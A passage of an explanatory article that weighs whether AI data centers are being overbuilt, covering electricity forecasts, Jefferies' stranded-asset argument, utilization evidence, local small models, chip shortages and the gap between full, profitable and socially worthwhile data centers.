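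| IEA scenario | Data center electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Slower adoption of AI and obstacles to construction | about 700 terawatt-hours |
| Faster efficiency gains | about 970 terawatt-hours |
| Main projection | about 1,200 terawatt-hours |
| Faster adoption and fewer limits on construction | about 1,700 terawatt-hours |

Faster efficiency gains lower the total by about a fifth, while different assumptions about adoption and construction change it by much more. The efficiency scenario assumes the same demand for AI services, so it leaves out any extra demand that the efficiency gains might create.

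Data centers will use more electricity than these forecasts project unless current growth slows considerably. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that computing capacity per watt improved by a factor of about 1.4 in 2025, mostly because newer chips use less energy per operation. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year for four years and capacity per watt kept improving at that rate, AI's power needs would rise about 12-fold. Starting from 10 gigawatts, they would reach roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of 2029, more than the IEA projected for all data centers in 2030.

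### The case that companies are building too much

The investment bank Jefferies argued in a September 2026 report that demand for computing will fall short of expectations. As 李 describes it in *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求，万亿美元数据中心资本开支面临考验*, the report contrasts signs of falling server use with capital spending at Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that could reach $990 billion in 2027. If demand grows more slowly than this investment, some data centers could become stranded assets, meaning they never earn back their cost.

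The evidence of falling use comes from Swerve Research Technologies, which tracks how long requests wait in Anthropic's queues. It inferred from these waiting times that server use in September was 26% below its peak in January and February. Waiting time is a weak measure of use because the two don't change in proportion. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. When u falls from 95% to 90%, the wait falls by more than half. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the formula Swerve used to convert waiting times into server use. Queues also shorten when a provider installs better software or limits how much its customers can use.

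Even if the 26% is right, people may not have used Anthropic's models less. If the company's serving capacity grew as fast as its compute spending, fourfold a year, it was about 2.4 times as large in September as at the winter peak. Its servers, though 26% less busy, would then have done about 1.8 times as much work. The figure would still matter to investors because capacity would have grown faster than use, but it covers only one company over a few months.

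李 also reports that Meta was negotiating in July to rent up to $10 billion of data center capacity to Anthropic over two years. Jefferies sees this as a sign that large technology companies need outside customers for the capacity they have built. It is equally a sign that Anthropic needed more capacity than it had, so one company may have a shortage while another has a surplus.

Jefferies' October note, as described in ServerNews' *Jefferies* (2026), concentrates on who will pay. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have $2.3 trillion in unfulfilled contracts, and about half of that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap Chinese and open models could force those two to lower their prices. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models, Chinese models processed 76 trillion tokens in the last full week of September, up from 4.4 trillion in late April. Models from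 the four largest American developers processed 14 trillion.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Chinese models on OpenRouter handled about 11 trillion tokens a day, while DeepSeek alone processed 155 trillion a day a few weeks later. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly or through a cloud company. The OpenRouter figures suggest that developers who can easily switch have moved toward cheaper models, but total use rose very quickly as they did so. This shift puts downward pressure on prices without reducing demand for hardware.

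The cloud companies' rising profits are weak evidence that the investment is paying off. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the annual profit of the four largest rose by $222 billion to $581 billion. ServerNews reports that other non-operating income, which includes gains on investments, rose by $224 billion, more than profit did. Jefferies suspects that holdings in unlisted AI companies account for part of this. If so, some of the profit depends on the value of the same companies that are expected to rent the data centers.

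Borrowing spreads the risk further. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England saw AI debt adding to risks in the global financial system, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Both views can be right, since lenders may finance data centers that later lose money.

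### Running small models locally

Even if people use far more AI, some of that use could move out of data centers. According to 李, *Intelligence per Watt*, a study by Stanford University and the AI company Together AI, found that small models were quickly catching up with large ones and had energy and computing costs 50% to 85% lower. Jefferies expects companies to run more of these models on their own machines. Banks and others with sensitive data already have a strong reason to do so.

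Running models locally would reduce the need for data centers in proportion to the computing it replaces, not the number of requests it handles. Suppose a service handles 80 short questions that take one unit of computing each and 20 agent sessions that take 50 units each. Moving all the questions to laptops removes 80% of the requests but only 80 of the 1,080 units of computing, or about 7%. Agent sessions with long contexts are the hardest to move, because they need strong models and a lot of memory. Even DeepSeek's relatively cheap V4.1-Flash is far too large for an ordinary laptop.

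A local machine usually serves one person, so it also loses the benefit of batching. That may not matter to someone who already owns a laptop. But if companies buy new equipment to run models locally, they could reduce the demand for large data centers while increasing the total amount of hardware.

### Signs of shortage

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows a shortage of hardware. Chip makers could not produce all the AI chips they might have sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks were fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor. Memory was still scarce in December 2026, when the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of available capacity. But production has risen quickly in some areas. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled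 between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Providers have also rationed access. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours. These measures show that capacity is short at the busiest times, but not how much of it is idle the rest of the day. A provider could reduce the need for new data centers without a better model or faster software by moving flexible work, such as overnight coding jobs, to quiet hours.

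If chip supply limits construction, an efficiency gain will at first let providers serve customers they had been turning away. It would lead to fewer data centers only after providers had met that demand. Memory orders can't show how close that point is, because companies that fear a shortage may order more than they need and then cancel some orders once supplies improve.

### Full, profitable and worth the cost

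People who argue about overbuilding often treat three questions as one: whether companies will use the data centers, whether investors will get their money back, and whether the benefits to society justify the electricity use and other costs.

A data center can be full and still lose money. Suppose a chip costs $2.26 an hour to own and run, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a B300, and its output sells for $4. Better software then triples the number of tokens it produces, but competition cuts the price per token tenfold. The chip now earns

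$4 × 3 / 10 = $1.20 an hour

and loses $1.06. The owner has already paid for the chip, so it makes sense to keep running it as long as the $1.20 covers the electricity and other running costs. Efficiency gains that spread to every provider can therefore hurt investors without leaving any chips idle. The losses would discourage new construction, but the existing data centers would go on using power. ServerNews cites a separate estimate that the industry would have to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031 to keep financing the infrastructure that forecasters expect it to need.

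Even if investors earn a poor return, customers can benefit by getting cheap AI from the hardware that investors overpaid for. A profitable data center can still do society more harm than good, since its neighbours may face higher electricity bills or compete with it for water. Gillin reports that one large site can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people, and that activists have organised more than 130 protests across dozens of US states. According to ServerNews, Google, Meta and Microsoft have backed a commitment to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure their data centers need. If they keep to it, prices for AI services will reflect more of those costs, and companies will have less reason to build where the costs exceed the benefits.

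Policymakers who want fewer data centers can't rely on efficiency alone, because its effect depends on how much more customers use when prices fall. If a tax on tokens rose just enough to cancel a tenfold fall in cost, customers would have no reason to use more, and the same services would need a tenth of the serving hardware. But customers would lose the benefit of lower prices, including uses of AI that only cheap tokens make possible. *Position* proposes its token tax for other reasons, mainly unemployment and inequality, and would delay it until AI had begun to transform economic growth, so that cheaper AI could spread first.
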